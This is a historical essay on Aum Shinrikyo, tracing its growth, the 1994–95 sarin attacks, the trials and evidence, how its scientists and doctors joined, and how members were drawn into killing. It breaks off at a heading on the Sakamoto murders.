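# Aum Shinrikyo and the recruitment of scientists by cults and armed groups

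## What Aum Shinrikyo was and how its crimes are known

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that combined yoga, Buddhist teaching and prophecies of the end of the world. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind acupuncturist whose original name was Chizuo Matsumoto. In June 1994 and March 1995, members of the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto (the shared name is a coincidence) and on the Tokyo subway, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. Sarin, a nerve agent, kills by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles so that the victim stops breathing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes Aum's use of it as the first lethal use of chemical weapons by anyone other than a government.

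Aum's own members made the sarin. A chemist, a virus researcher and a physician were among those who worked on the group's weapons, and all of them had joined Aum before anyone asked them to make a weapon. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues call the group the most ambitious terrorists in history to have sought chemical and biological weapons.

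People like these are technical insiders, meaning that their training, job or authorised access gives a group something it could not easily get otherwise. Both a chemist who can make a poison and a clerk who holds the key to a storeroom are technical insiders. A trained person also brings tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that comes from hands-on experience and is hard to pass on in writing. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports an example that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave when the first edition of the study came out. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons a person who has the right training can follow a recipe.

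### From yoga school to sarin attacks

Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in February 1984, after breaking with Agonshu, one of Japan's newer Buddhist movements. The next year an occult magazine printed a photograph that appeared to show him floating in the air, and the article attracted many people who wanted such experiences. He began to say that he had a mission to save the world from a coming catastrophe.

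In September 1986 he founded the group's first commune and created a class of renunciates, members who lived in its communes. The Japanese word for them, *shukkesha*, is an old Buddhist term for a person who leaves home for a monastic life. Aum took the word literally, and renunciates gave up their jobs, cut all ties with relatives and friends, and handed every possession to the group.

The group took the name Aum Shinrikyo in July 1987. Until then, many followers had thought of themselves as yoga students. In *Aum Shinrikyō and Its Use of the Media*, Watanabe (2005) cites a former member who said a third of the disciples left when the school became a religion. New recruits soon replaced them. In the table, the figures for 1986 to 1989 come from Danzig and colleagues, who took most of them from the religion scholar Ian Reader, and the figures for 1995 come from the World Religions and Spirituality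 Project.

| Year | Members in Japan | Renunciates |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 35 | 3 |
| 1987 | about 1,300 | 30 |
| 1988 | about 2,300 | 117 |
| 1989 | about 4,000 | 390 |
| 1995 | about 10,000 | about 1,100 |

These numbers are approximate, and other counts differ. Watanabe counts 330 renunciates in 1989, and *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, a security review by Japan's Ministry of Justice, puts total membership at 11,400 at the time of the subway attack. Watanabe also counts some 30,000 followers in Russia by 1995, after only about three years of activity there. The differences between counts don't change the proportions much. About one Japanese member in ten was a renunciate, and the inner circle that planned and carried out the serious crimes numbered roughly a dozen. Many other members, some of them quite senior, seem not to have known how far the weapons work went.

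In August 1988 Aum opened a large commune at Fujinomiya, near Mount Fuji. Its main centre was later at Kamikuishiki, a village in neighbouring Yamanashi prefecture, where the group also had laboratories. By then Asahara was saying that 30,000 enlightened renunciates could avert the catastrophe, but Aum never came near that number.

The Tokyo government registered Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989. It had at first refused because parents complained that their children, some of them minors, had vanished into the communes, but it gave way after Aum's members held demonstrations, sent letters and threatened to sue the governor. Registration brought tax relief and a good deal of protection from state interference. Six months earlier, members had committed their first murder, which the authorities did not know about. In November 1989 members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented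 the families, along with his wife and infant son.

In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all of them lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of about half a million. In April he took more than a thousand members to a seminar on the southern island of Ishigaki and told them that the end was near. About 500 of them became renunciates, which brought the total to 800 by Watanabe's count. From that spring on, a few members with scientific training worked on biological weapons, and later on chemical ones.

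In 1991 and 1992 Asahara appeared on popular television programmes and lectured at leading universities, and well-known intellectuals interviewed him for magazines. At the time, Sakamoto's disappearance was still unsolved, and Aum denied any involvement.

In June 1994 Aum declared its own government, with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred ruler". On 27 June members released sarin in Matsumoto, in central Japan, to attack judges who were hearing a case involving the group. They killed seven people and injured more than 500. Months passed before anyone publicly connected Aum with the attack. On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri* reported that investigators had found a sarin-related chemical residue near the Kamikuishiki commune. Aum said at a press conference that it was the victim of gas attacks, and blamed the Japanese and American armed forces.

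By March the police were preparing to raid Aum. Asahara learned of this on 18 March and ordered an attack on Tokyo, probably to throw the police into confusion. During the morning rush hour of 20 March, members released sarin on five trains on three subway lines. The lines meet at Kasumigaseki, the district where the government ministries and the National Police Agency are located.

### The dead, the trials and what remains

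Accounts of the subway attack give 12, 13 or 14 deaths. The totals grew as people attributed further deaths to the attack; the sources do not disagree about what happened that morning. The oldest figure, 12, persists in works that draw on earlier official statements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, for example, takes it from a US State Department report of 2010. Most later accounts, including those of Danzig and colleagues and the World Religions and Spirituality Project, give 13. The count of 14 includes a woman who was left severely disabled by the gas and died in 2020. Some 6,000 people sought medical treatment.

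Police raided Aum's buildings two days later and arrested hundreds of members over the following months. They found Asahara on 16 May. Hideo Murai, who had overseen the weapons programs, never stood trial because a man stabbed him to death in front of television cameras on 23 April. Between 80 and 90 percent of the members left. A court stripped Aum of its status as a religious corporation before the end of the year.

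The trials lasted until November 2011. By then, according to *Impact and Ramifications* (Baffelli and Reader, 2012), courts had tried 189 people. They sentenced 13 to death, five to life imprisonment and 80 to shorter prison terms, gave 87 suspended sentences, fined a few and acquitted one. The total excludes the last fugitives. One gave himself up on New Year's Eve 2011, and police caught the last, a former bodyguard of Asahara's, in June 2012. Asahara's own trial ran from 1996 to 2004 and ended in a death sentence. Japan hanged him and six others on 6 July 2018, and the remaining six on 26 July.

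Three main successor groups still exist: Aleph, a group that broke away from Aleph, and Hikari no Wa. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教の危険性* gives an official count of about 1,600 members in February 2025, some 250 of them renunciates. The state keeps the groups under surveillance. 日本時事新聞 reported in *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026) that the Public Security Intelligence Agency asked on 2 November 2026 to extend the surveillance beyond January 2027.

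### Court records, memoirs and prison interviews

Nearly everything known about the planning of these crimes comes from people who took part in them. The largest body of evidence is the court record. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who was one of the subway attackers, made a full confession in 1995. Other senior members also confessed, and the police learned only then who had killed the Sakamoto family. But defendants facing the death penalty have reasons to shift blame. Asahara maintained that his disciples had committed the crimes and that he was not responsible, while the disciples stood to gain by saying they had followed orders. These motives hardly matter where physical evidence, such as the chemical traces police found at Kamikuishiki, supports the testimony, but they matter a good deal for claims about who first proposed something in private.

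The police were also building a prosecution, and Danzig and colleagues note that investigators concentrated on proving the sarin attacks and paid less attention to Aum as an organisation. This left the biological program the least well documented. They quote the terrorism researcher John Parachini, who complained that accounts of it lack forensic evidence and depend on news reports and trial testimony. Some of that testimony also reaches foreign readers second-hand. Danzig and colleagues cite several important statements from the journalist Shoko Egawa's courtroom reports, as translated by an American government service.

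Several convicted members have written about their time in Aum. Hayashi published a book in 1998, and Kiyohide Hayakawa, who handled the group's purchases, published another in 2005. Baffelli and Reader value both books for showing that the two men sincerely believed, while committing murder, that they were saving people. Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016) reports that Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's physician, wrote a short memoir on death row for a chemistry magazine and called his former guru a "criminal" in it. All three wrote after they had lost their faith and knew their sentences. Their recollections are probably a better guide to how members justified a killing than to who proposed it. The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed eight members for a book and acknowledged making little effort to check what they told him.

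The third source is the prison interviews on which Danzig's study is based. Danzig began visiting Aum prisoners at the Tokyo Detention House in 2008 and returned with a larger team in 2010. The last conversations took place in 2012, and letters filled some of the gaps. The interviewers asked about matters the courts had mostly left aside, such as which experiments had failed and why, and how the leaders had made decisions.

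Prison visits lasted only thirty minutes at first, and never more than an hour. The prison allowed no recording and admitted no more than three authors at a time. Only two people on the team spoke Japanese, so much of the conversation was in a mixture of Japanese and English, and scientific vocabulary made it harder still. The authors think that many of the prisoners answered honestly, but they warn of memory lapses and incorrect statements.

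Their notes support the warning. Nakagawa, who helped them more than anyone else, said in March 2010 that a single mouse had died in a test of one of Aum's biological products. That October, he remembered more than a hundred mice dying. He also acknowledged that the number of attacks depends on how they are defined. Between 20 and 40 times in 1990, members released what they believed was a toxin. Nakagawa said this could be called 20 to 40 attacks, a single series, or no attack at all, because the material was harmless. Totals of Aum's attacks in different books may therefore not be directly comparable.

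Some claims are better supported. Nakagawa recalled that stray bacteria had spoiled the biological program's cultures, and Kenichi Hirose, a physicist who had worked in the program, said the same in his own letter. For the second edition, the authors questioned the group's chief chemist again and revised their account of how much sarin Aum had made in its laboratory and how much in its factory.

The most serious gap in the study is the lack of interviews with the men at the top. Murai was dead, and Asahara, who had largely refused to cooperate even with his own lawyers, appeared to have suffered a mental collapse. The study also lacks the account of Seiichi Endo, the virus researcher who ran the biological program, because he would not talk to the interviewers and Japan's rules for death row prisoners were a further obstacle. Much of its information about Endo's failures comes from Nakagawa,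 who had told Asahara at the time that Endo's material was no good. Endo and Nakagawa were both among the thirteen Aum members Japan executed in 2018.

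## How Aum's scientists and doctors joined

Asahara had followers before any scientists joined. Danzig and colleagues name two of the first, the office workers Eriko Iida and Hisako Ishii, who felt tied to clerical jobs and wanted to do something more important with their lives. Asahara put his pupils through hard yoga exercises and initiated them by pressing his thumb to their foreheads, which he said sent good energy in and drew bad energy out. Pupils who took to the exercises rose as the group grew. Ten years later Ishii was Aum's finance minister and Iida also held a ministry.

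Scientists and doctors began to join in 1986 and 1987. Asahara's first book, published in March 1986, told readers that they could develop supernatural powers by following its instructions. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) describes an inward-looking religion in which believers sought *gedatsu*, or emancipation, through intense ascetic practice. Followers had a set programme and could judge their progress by what they felt in their own bodies. The religious anthropologist Ueshima, in *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, suggests that this was refreshing for science graduates, who had learned mostly from books.

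Aum did not appeal to recruits by advocating violence. In his early sermons, Asahara upheld the Buddhist rule against killing and told his followers to stay sober and keep their tempers. He predicted a catastrophe but said that enough enlightened people could prevent it.

### Readers of books and magazines

Fumihiro Joyu, later Aum's spokesman, had been fascinated by UFOs and psychic powers since his teens. He studied telecommunications at Waseda, a leading private university in Tokyo. As a graduate student he read *Twilight Zone*, the occult magazine that had printed the levitation photograph, and in the summer of 1986 he went to an Aum seminar. He finished his master's degree in 1987, started work at Japan's space agency, and left after a month to become a renunciate.

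Kiyohide Hayakawa was thirteen years older and had a settled career. He had been a far-left student activist in the late 1960s, then worked on golf courses and housing developments for a large construction company before moving to a design consultancy in Osaka. He was married and devoted to science fiction and books on psychic powers. In 1986 he read one of Asahara's books and joined. He founded the Osaka branch the next year, and when a well-known Tokyo company tried to hire him, he declined in order to keep running the branch.

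Hideo Murai, who later headed Aum's science ministry, studied physics at Osaka University and did his graduation research on X-rays from objects in space. A classmate remembered him as a quiet man with good marks. He then worked in research and development at Kobe Steel. According to Danzig and colleagues, he lost interest in the job after two years and was drawn to an Aum publication on yoga and psychic powers. He and his wife honeymooned in Nepal, at a time when most couples went to Hawaii. After they returned, he resigned and became a renunciate in 1987.

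Accounts of Murai's education conflict. Danzig and colleagues write that he graduated in 1981 and went straight to Kobe Steel. He would then have grown bored there two years later, in 1983, but Asahara did not open his yoga studio until 1984. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), which takes its biographies from the *Japan Times*, says Murai went to graduate school in physics before he started the job. A two-year master's course would make the dates fit, since he would then have grown bored in about 1985, the year of the *Twilight Zone* article. Some popular accounts give him a doctorate in astrophysics. He would hardly have had time to earn one between 1981 and starting a job he had held for some years by 1987, so he most likely had a master's degree.

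The *Japan Times* biographies differ on other men too. They give Hayakawa a master's degree in architecture from Osaka University and Joyu one in artificial intelligence. Danzig and colleagues write that Hayakawa studied agricultural engineering at Osaka Prefecture University, specialising in planning green spaces. Their later account is probably more reliable, because the newspaper compiled its profiles within months of the subway attack.

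Kenichi Hirose also came to Aum through a book. He graduated top of his class in applied physics at Waseda in 1987, then researched high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance and that many physicists were then racing to understand. He published a paper with his supervisor that summer, and around then began to wonder whether his studies could benefit society. In 1988 he came across Asahara's books and wrote to him, and Asahara asked him to become a renunciate. He did so in 1989, when he had a master's degree and a job offer from the electronics company NEC.

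Hirose wrote his own account in 2008, while on death row. A photojournalist, Shoichi Fujita, had asked him for material for talks warning university students about cults, and Hirose wrote a manuscript called "To Students". *Between Science and Religion* (2025), by the philosopher Morioka, reports that the manuscript opens by asking readers whether they have ever wondered about the meaning of life. Hirose meant the purpose for which he had been born, and he wrote that he was drawn into Aum because it seemed to answer that question directly. He had lost his faith by then and was writing twenty years after joining, for students he wanted to protect. Still, he had little to gain by choosing this motive over a more flattering one, and it agrees with what other members have said.

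### Experiences that needed explaining

As a medical student in Kyoto, Tomomasa Nakagawa believed that he could slip into altered states of consciousness without any training. This confused him, and he turned to Aum to make sense of it. He joined in February 1988, three months before he graduated. Asahara noticed him because of his apparent sensitivity to these states. Nakagawa worked for about a year as a junior doctor, and on 31 August 1989 he became a renunciate and Asahara's personal physician.

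Masami Tsuchiya, who became the group's chief chemist, had a similar history. He was a withdrawn child who often had strong déjà vu. He asked a teacher about it, but the explanation did not satisfy him. He took up yoga because he wanted a rational account of his religious feelings. He considered going to the Himalayas to learn more but decided this was unrealistic and went to university instead. In the summer of 1986, after he and his girlfriend separated, he injured himself. To his surprise, first the grief and then the physical pain disappeared, and he wanted a rational explanation for this too.

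On 23 April 1989 a friend took him to an Aum meditation hall. While he sat in a yoga posture looking at a photograph of Asahara, he felt himself leave his body. He was then studying chemistry at the University of Tsukuba, where he earned a master's degree. He stopped going to the university in June 1990. His parents found out a year later and confined him at home, but he escaped at the end of the summer and took refuge in an Aum hall. He became a renunciate on 5 September 1991.

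Both men had their troubling experiences before they met anyone from Aum. Asahara took such experiences seriously and explained them within a system, which Tsuchiya's teacher had not done. The sensation of leaving his body during his first session must also have looked to Tsuchiya like an experimental result, since he had followed a procedure and something had happened. A chemist could join without feeling that he had given up on evidence, although one striking sensation could not show whether Asahara's explanation of it was true.

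The Senate staff, again drawing on the *Japan Times*, gave a different reason for Tsuchiya's decision, writing that he had reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed him and wrote that he spent the year after becoming a renunciate absorbed in religious training. Good laboratories may have helped to keep him there later. Morioka, relying on press reports, also mentions that some of Aum's scientists came for its ample money and the freedom to do their own research, but names none of them.

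### A virologist and a surgeon

Seiichi Endo's motives are the hardest to establish. He would not talk to Danzig's team, so their biography of him gives only dates and places. He studied at a university of agriculture and veterinary medicine in Hokkaido, then did graduate work on genes connected with AIDS at Kyoto University's virus research centre. He joined Aum in 1987 and became a renunciate in 1988.

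More is known about Endo's first work for Aum, which involved initiation rituals rather than weapons. Recruits had become too numerous for Asahara to initiate each one in person, so Endo proposed that they consume something from the guru's body instead. For several thousand dollars, a recruit could drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Aum claimed that a medical laboratory at Kyoto University had analysed the blood and found a special form of DNA in it. Endo, a biologist from Kyoto, was useful to Aum years before anyone asked for a weapon because he could make a ritual sound scientific. Before Aum members murdered him, the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto checked the claim about the blood and learned that the university had never tested it.

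Ikuo Hayashi was the oldest of the group's prominent specialists and had the most to give up. A doctor's son and a graduate of Keio University in Tokyo, he was head of circulatory medicine at a national hospital north-east of the capital. He became a renunciate in 1990, when he was in his forties. Morioka cites press reports that Hayashi had begun to doubt whether his advanced techniques did anything for his patients' souls. Hidetoshi Takahashi, a former member, similarly thought that Hayashi had worked to save people and wanted to practise religion instead of medicine once he realised that he was not saving them "at a fundamental level".

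This evidence is second-hand, and a man who has killed has an obvious reason to claim a noble motive. But Baffelli and Reader found his 1998 book sincere, and his career also suggests he was sincere, since he already had any money or standing Aum could have offered him.

### What science had left unanswered

Takahashi had been a geology student who kept asking what a human being was and why he had been born. He went to hear Asahara lecture and asked him about approaching such questions scientifically. Asahara told him he was unlikely to find the answers that way. Takahashi had already half suspected this, and the reply stayed with him.

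Morioka draws a general explanation from cases like this. He was the same age as Murai and had also gone to university to study physics, expecting it to tell him why the world existed and what his life was for. Within a year he had concluded that it never would. His classmates told him that such questions had no answers, so they had stopped thinking about them. Morioka thinks a scientific career rewards people who can put these questions aside, while those who can't tend to fall behind, lose their sense of who they are, and become easy for a new religion to win over. Ueshima similarly says that people who reason well are quicker to see the limits of reason, as a doctor sees the limits of medicine.

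The first half of Morioka's explanation fits Takahashi, Hirose and probably Hayashi. The part about falling behind does not fit well. Hirose was top of his class and had a job waiting, Joyu had just started at the space agency, and Hayashi ran a hospital department. Murai was bored at Kobe Steel, but nothing suggests that he was failing there. Tsuchiya did drop out, but more than a year after his first visit to Aum, so his attachment to the group was more likely a cause of his dropping out than a result. These men had lost interest in careers they were succeeding at, which an employer or a professor would have had trouble noticing.

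None of this was unique to scientists. Fair Observer's *Cult Attraction* (2015) describes a student of Indian philosophy who had read more than 2,000 books on religion when he picked up a couple of Aum's, found their ideas surprisingly progressive, and joined in the autumn of 1987. According to The Independent, young people in general were attracted by a purposeful life in rural communes and ecstasy through yoga. Takahashi recalled members who wanted supernatural powers, others who were drawn to Asahara's apparent compassion, and others who believed that Aum had cured an illness. Some came for darker reasons. Shinichi Hosoi, a former member interviewed by Haruki Murakami, liked Aum's books because they stated clearly that the world was evil, and he had always thought that it might as well be destroyed. The idea pleased him, but he had no plan to act on it.

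### How believers became weapons workers

In the autumn of 1989, after deciding to have Sakamoto killed, Asahara asked his senior followers what the strongest poison was. Murai reportedly named a bacterial toxin, but Aum had none, and the killers used other means. Asahara would presumably have asked this question earlier if he had been recruiting scientists to build weapons.

After the election defeat of February 1990, Asahara told Murai, Endo, Hayakawa and Tomomitsu Niimi to obtain the bacterium that makes the toxin. Niimi later enforced discipline among the members. Endo was the only biologist of the four, and the other three had already taken part in murders on Asahara's orders. The table shows how long each scientist and doctor had been involved with Aum when he worked on weapons or, in Hayashi's case, used one.

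| Name | Field | First known contact | Became a renunciate | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murai | Physics | mid-1980s | 1987 | spring 1990 |
| Endo | Virology | 1987 | 1988 | spring 1990 |
| Nakagawa | Medicine | by February 1988 | August 1989 | 1990 |
| Hirose | Applied physics | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
| Tsuchiya | Chemistry | April 1989 | September 1991 | 1993 |
| Hayashi | Heart surgery | by 1990 | 1990 | March 1995 |

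The date for Tsuchiya comes from the World Religions and Spirituality Project, which places his secret work on sarin with Endo in 1993. The date for Hayashi is that of the subway attack. The Senate staff, writing only seven months after the attack, called Hayashi a key player in developing the sarin, but later accounts credit Tsuchiya and Endo with the chemistry.

None of the six started working on weapons less than about two years after first contact with Aum, and Tsuchiya took about four. The time from becoming a renunciate to starting on weapons was shorter, and for Nakagawa it was less than a year. Of the six, he was also the one most clearly chosen for his training. Asahara included him in the group that killed the Sakamoto family only about two months after he became a renunciate, and Danzig and colleagues think this was probably because he was a doctor. So the leaders did not always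 wait for trust to build slowly, though Nakagawa had by then belonged to Aum for twenty-one months and saw Asahara constantly.

The men's training mostly did not match their work, which is further evidence that Aum had not recruited them for it. An astrophysicist oversaw the weapons programs. A virologist led an attempt to grow bacteria, and Hirose, who had trained on superconductors, ran production under him. Only Tsuchiya, a chemist who made chemicals, had a job that matched his degree. Danzig and colleagues found that senior members did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut the programs off from skills other members may have had. An organisation hiring for the task would have looked for a bacteriologist, but Asahara gave the work to people he already trusted.

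Asahara had come to trust Aum's scientific leaders because of their religious practice. Danzig and colleagues stress that all of them trained hard, and that Asahara awarded them ranks of spiritual attainment for it. Ueshima adds that promotion by merit suited a generation that had grown up measuring itself by test scores.

Nakagawa, an insider, described the change in a similar way. Japan Today reported that he wrote in his memoir that Asahara had turned what was otherwise a religious group into one that made chemical weapons and committed murder. Nakagawa has an interest in blaming Asahara, but the dates support his account. The earliest sign of a military plan that Danzig and colleagues report is from 1989, when Asahara told Joyu to prepare to turn the religious organisation into an army. Murai, Endo, Nakagawa and Hirose had all joined before 1989.

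Tsuchiya and Hayashi became renunciates later, and the case is less clear for them. By the end of 1989 the Sakamoto family had vanished, an Aum badge had turned up in their flat, and the press was openly hostile. Anyone who gave up a career for Aum after that had heard the suspicions and decided not to believe them. The hundreds who became renunciates around the time of the Ishigaki seminar, five months after the disappearance, did the same. Asahara's preaching had also grown darker, and by 1991 he was calling the end of the world inevitable. The later recruits joined a group that talked a great deal about mass death, and those who believed its leaders thought they would be the ones to survive it.

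### Canvassing on campus

There is good evidence that Aum sought out students at Japan's best universities. Times Higher Education's *Students warned off cult charmers* (1995) cites officials at the University of Tokyo, who said Aum's representatives had handed out questionnaires and free calendars on the main campus. Police in Kyoto said members had infiltrated several university clubs, including the fortune-telling club at Doshisha University. Aum said it concentrated on leading universities because the country's top students were better able to understand its complicated doctrines.

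New religions in Japan commonly recruited on campuses. Morioka remembers universities full of recruiters in the late 1970s, some years before Aum existed, and he argued with several of them. They readily agreed that science could not answer questions of life and death, but when he asked how their own religion answered those questions, they could only say that their scriptures were true because they were scriptures. He suspects that an invitation based on mystical experience, like Aum's, would have interested him more.

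Morioka has also tried to reconstruct how a recruiter might have approached a doubting science student. The recruiter would start by asking the student what happens after death. He would point out that science describes dying in detail but can offer a frightened patient only sleeping pills and antidepressants. Then he would ask whether a person should give a lifetime to something so powerless, and mention that his own religion had a clear answer. Morioka calls this a hypothesis. He had met such recruiters but had never been one or seen a manual, so his account is evidence only of what might have worked on someone like him.

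Aum also recruited outside the best universities. According to *南山宗教文化研究所所蔵オウム真理教関係未公開資料の意義について* (2009), an article published by the Nanzan Institute for Religion and Culture in Nagoya, one of the institute's researchers prepared a warning in the early 1990s because Aum was soliciting at a secondary school. The Senate staff's list of recruiting methods included leaflets, street-corner preaching, campus classes in yoga, meditation and herbal healing, and the group's own bookshops, computer shops and noodle restaurants. Aum also had a department for new followers.

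The claim that Aum targeted people for particular skills needs separate evidence. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was told, and its staff accepted, that Aum recruited from the armed forces, the police, and "certain key technological industries and faculties". The staff had considerable evidence about soldiers, including a list of hundreds of names that investigators had recovered and the testimony of former members. They acknowledged that the evidence on companies was thinner, and they gave no example for university faculties. The most direct testimony about recruiting for particular jobs came from two former members, who said that Aum had specifically recruited working-class people for construction and for its military force.

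Danzig and colleagues write that many members came from universities where Asahara had lectured, but they give no figures. Asahara gave his best-known lectures at leading universities in 1991 and 1992. By then, all six scientists and doctors had found Aum, and five were renunciates. Murai and Hirose came to Aum through things they had read, Nakagawa through his own altered states, and Tsuchiya through a friend. It is less clear how Endo and Hayashi first heard of the group. There is no evidence that a campus recruiter made the first approach in any of the six cases.

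Mind-altering drugs do not explain how Aum's scientists joined, since one of them, Tsuchiya, made the group's LSD after he had become a renunciate. Some experts told the Senate staff that Aum's recruiting succeeded because of such drugs, along with sleep deprivation and isolation, and many former members have described these methods.

Aum had reasons to want well-educated members before it wanted weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Police Probe Focuses on Sect’s In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* described a promotional video in which scientists from top universities, dressed in white Indian-style clothes, talked about reaching enlightenment with the help of high-tech treatments. One treatment was an electronic headset that was supposed to match the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's. The Senate staff put its price at $10,000 a month. A physicist in the video made such a headset easier to sell,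 so Aum had reason to recruit at the best universities. As a result, scientists were already available when Asahara turned to weapons.

### A religion for the elite?

Much of what outsiders believed about Aum's membership came from that same publicity and from the arrests. Newspapers wrote about elite scientists within days of the attack, and Ueshima later called it inevitable that so many followers were graduates of elite universities, but he gave no count. The man guarding the door of Aum's Tokyo headquarters when the *Los Angeles Times* called had been an artist. The Senate staff reported many highly trained graduates among the followers, but also a number of working-class members with little education.

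The picture of Aum as an educated elite is most accurate for its leaders. Danzig and colleagues list the twelve people who held the two highest ranks below Asahara. At least five of them (Murai, Joyu, Hayakawa, Endo and Tsuchiya) had scientific or technical training. But the higher of these two ranks did not require a degree. Three of its five holders were Asahara's wife, his third daughter, who was still a child, and his mistress Hisako Ishii, a former office worker.

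For the membership as a whole, the useful figure would be the base rate, meaning the share of Japan's scientists and doctors who joined. Nobody seems to have counted them, but the size of Aum's science ministry gives a rough upper limit. The Senate staff reported that the ministry had more than 300 members, "including a number of skilled scientists". Many of them can't have been scientists, since Aum needed many people for building and factory work. Japan had very roughly half a million researchers and 200,000 doctors at the time, so if all 300 members had been scientists or doctors, about one in 2,300 of these professionals would have joined. The five who did technical work on weapons, Murai, Endo, Nakagawa, Hirose and Tsuchiya, amount to one in 140,000.

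These numbers do not show whether scientists were more likely to join than other people. Aum had about 10,000 members in a country of some 125 million, or one person in 12,500. The rate among scientists was at most one in 2,300, which would be high by comparison, but the true figure could be several times lower. Members also tended to be young, so a fair comparison would be with other people of similar age and education. Scientists may well have been over-represented in Aum, but the figures show that joining was extremely rare among them.

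Joining was probably rare even among people who came across Aum's message and were drawn to it, though there is no count of those who read the magazine article, attended a lecture or took a free calendar. Morioka, who was drawn to it, once picked up a book by Asahara with a levitation photograph on the cover. He felt an embarrassed excitement and started reading it in the shop, but decided not to buy it. He believes that he could easily have become a member, and that luck had a lot to do with his not joining.

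A low rate was enough for Asahara's purposes. By the end of 1989, a few months before the weapons work began, Murai, Endo, Nakagawa and Hirose were among Aum's few hundred renunciates.

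## How members were drawn into killing

Two of those four, Murai and Nakagawa, had by then killed people on Asahara's orders, though Aum had killed nobody when they joined. Between September 1988 and November 1989, its leaders hid an accidental death, murdered a member who knew about it, and then murdered the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto and his family. Three men took part in all of these crimes, and each murder also involved two people who had not taken part in the earlier ones.

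### The burned body

In late September 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima died during religious training. Danzig and colleagues write that he drowned, while Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) gives the cause as heart failure during a cold-water exercise. Both call it an accident. Aum wanted to register as a religious corporation, and news of the death would have harmed its chances.

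Asahara called in his wife Tomoko, his mistress Hisako Ishii, Murai, Hayakawa and another senior member, Kazuaki Okazaki. Hayakawa later described the meeting in court. Asahara said that the movement had only just gained momentum and would lose it if the death became public, then asked for their opinions. Tomoko suggested keeping quiet, provided they could make sure nobody found out. Hisako Ishii and Hayakawa agreed. Asahara then asked the followers who had been at the scene, and none objected.

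Hayakawa, Murai and Okazaki burned the body in the ceremonial fire where Aum offered fruit and vegetables to its gods. Hisako Ishii and others crushed the bones, and Hayakawa and Okazaki scattered the ashes in a lake. This was a crime under Japanese law, and according to Danzig and colleagues, it was the first the leaders committed.

Asahara made his wishes clear before asking for anyone's view, so anyone who objected would have had to contradict the guru and the colleagues who had already agreed with him. Afterwards, nobody could report the crime without admitting a part in it. Hayakawa gave this account while on trial and facing a possible death sentence, so he had reason to make Asahara look responsible. But he also admitted supporting the cover-up himself, which can't have helped his defence.

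One witness, an early disciple named Sanae Ouchi, was so shocked to see the body burning that she told her brother Toshihiro. She then confessed to Asahara that she had told him, because members believed Asahara could read their minds. Asahara sent for Toshihiro, who admitted what he knew, promised to say nothing, and five months later helped commit a murder.

### The murder of Shuji Taguchi

Shuji Taguchi, a close friend of Majima, had seen him die and knew about the cover-up. In February 1989 Taguchi lost faith in Aum and decided to leave. According to Fair Observer, he said he would go to the police, but Danzig and colleagues write only that Asahara feared Taguchi would.

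Asahara kept Taguchi tied up in a container at the commune and asked Murai, Hayakawa, Okazaki, Toshihiro Ouchi and Tomomitsu Niimi what to do about him. He sent them to find out whether Taguchi still intended to leave. When they reported that he did, Asahara told them to kill Taguchi. The five men strangled him with a rope and burned his body.

Ouchi said at his own trial that Asahara always used several people for a crime, and that they watched one another. He said each of them, himself included, hesitated to go against what the group seemed to have agreed and assumed that somebody else would protest if something was wrong. Danzig and colleagues conclude that members took part in many crimes without any clear sense of having made their own decision.

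Niimi remembered the same killing differently. In a statement that prosecutors read out at Hayakawa's trial, he said he had felt "a sense of mission" to kill Taguchi and considered Aum's crimes "absolutely right" (Japan Times, 1998). He was still loyal to Asahara at the time. Among the five, Asahara could use both a member who waited for someone else to object and one who believed he was doing his duty.

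### Poa

On 7 April 1989, about two months after Taguchi's death, Asahara preached a justification for killing. He based it on *poa*, a term from Tibetan Buddhism. As Fair Observer explains, an advanced practitioner was supposed to be able to perform rituals that helped a dying or dead person pass safely into the next life. Asahara had performed such rituals for dead members and their relatives.

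Asahara now extended the idea to the living. In his teaching, a person who does wrong builds up bad karma, the moral consequences of one's acts, and suffers for it in later lives. Someone with enough bad karma faces ages in hell. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could foresee this and kill the wrongdoer before the karma grew worse, which would give the soul a better rebirth. By this reasoning, the men who strangled Taguchi had done him a kindness, because if he had gone to the police, he would have obstructed Aum's mission to save the world and suffered for it after death.

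The argument could justify killing almost anyone who threatened Aum, because the bad karma came from opposing Aum. Nobody could check it, since nobody could observe what happened to the victim's soul. But according to *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), by a journalist who attended many of the trials, Aum's rules still forbade taking life, and even senior members could not set them aside on their own judgement. Only Asahara could authorise a killing, and members testified that they called such killings "salvation", so a member could accept poa and still believe that murder was wrong.

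Since the sermon came after the murder, it can't by itself explain why five men killed Taguchi. But Aum members already believed that a person could benefit from harsh treatment. According to Shimazono, they thought suffering removed bad karma, and Aum used this belief to justify abusing some of them. In mid-1988, before Majima died, Asahara had ordered his wife to become a follower. When she refused, he struck her fifty times with a cane and shut her in a dark room for seven weeks to meditate. She gave in, rose to the highest rank below him, and later said she was grateful. So the other leaders had an example of a victim who agreed that violence had been for her own good.

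### The Sakamoto family

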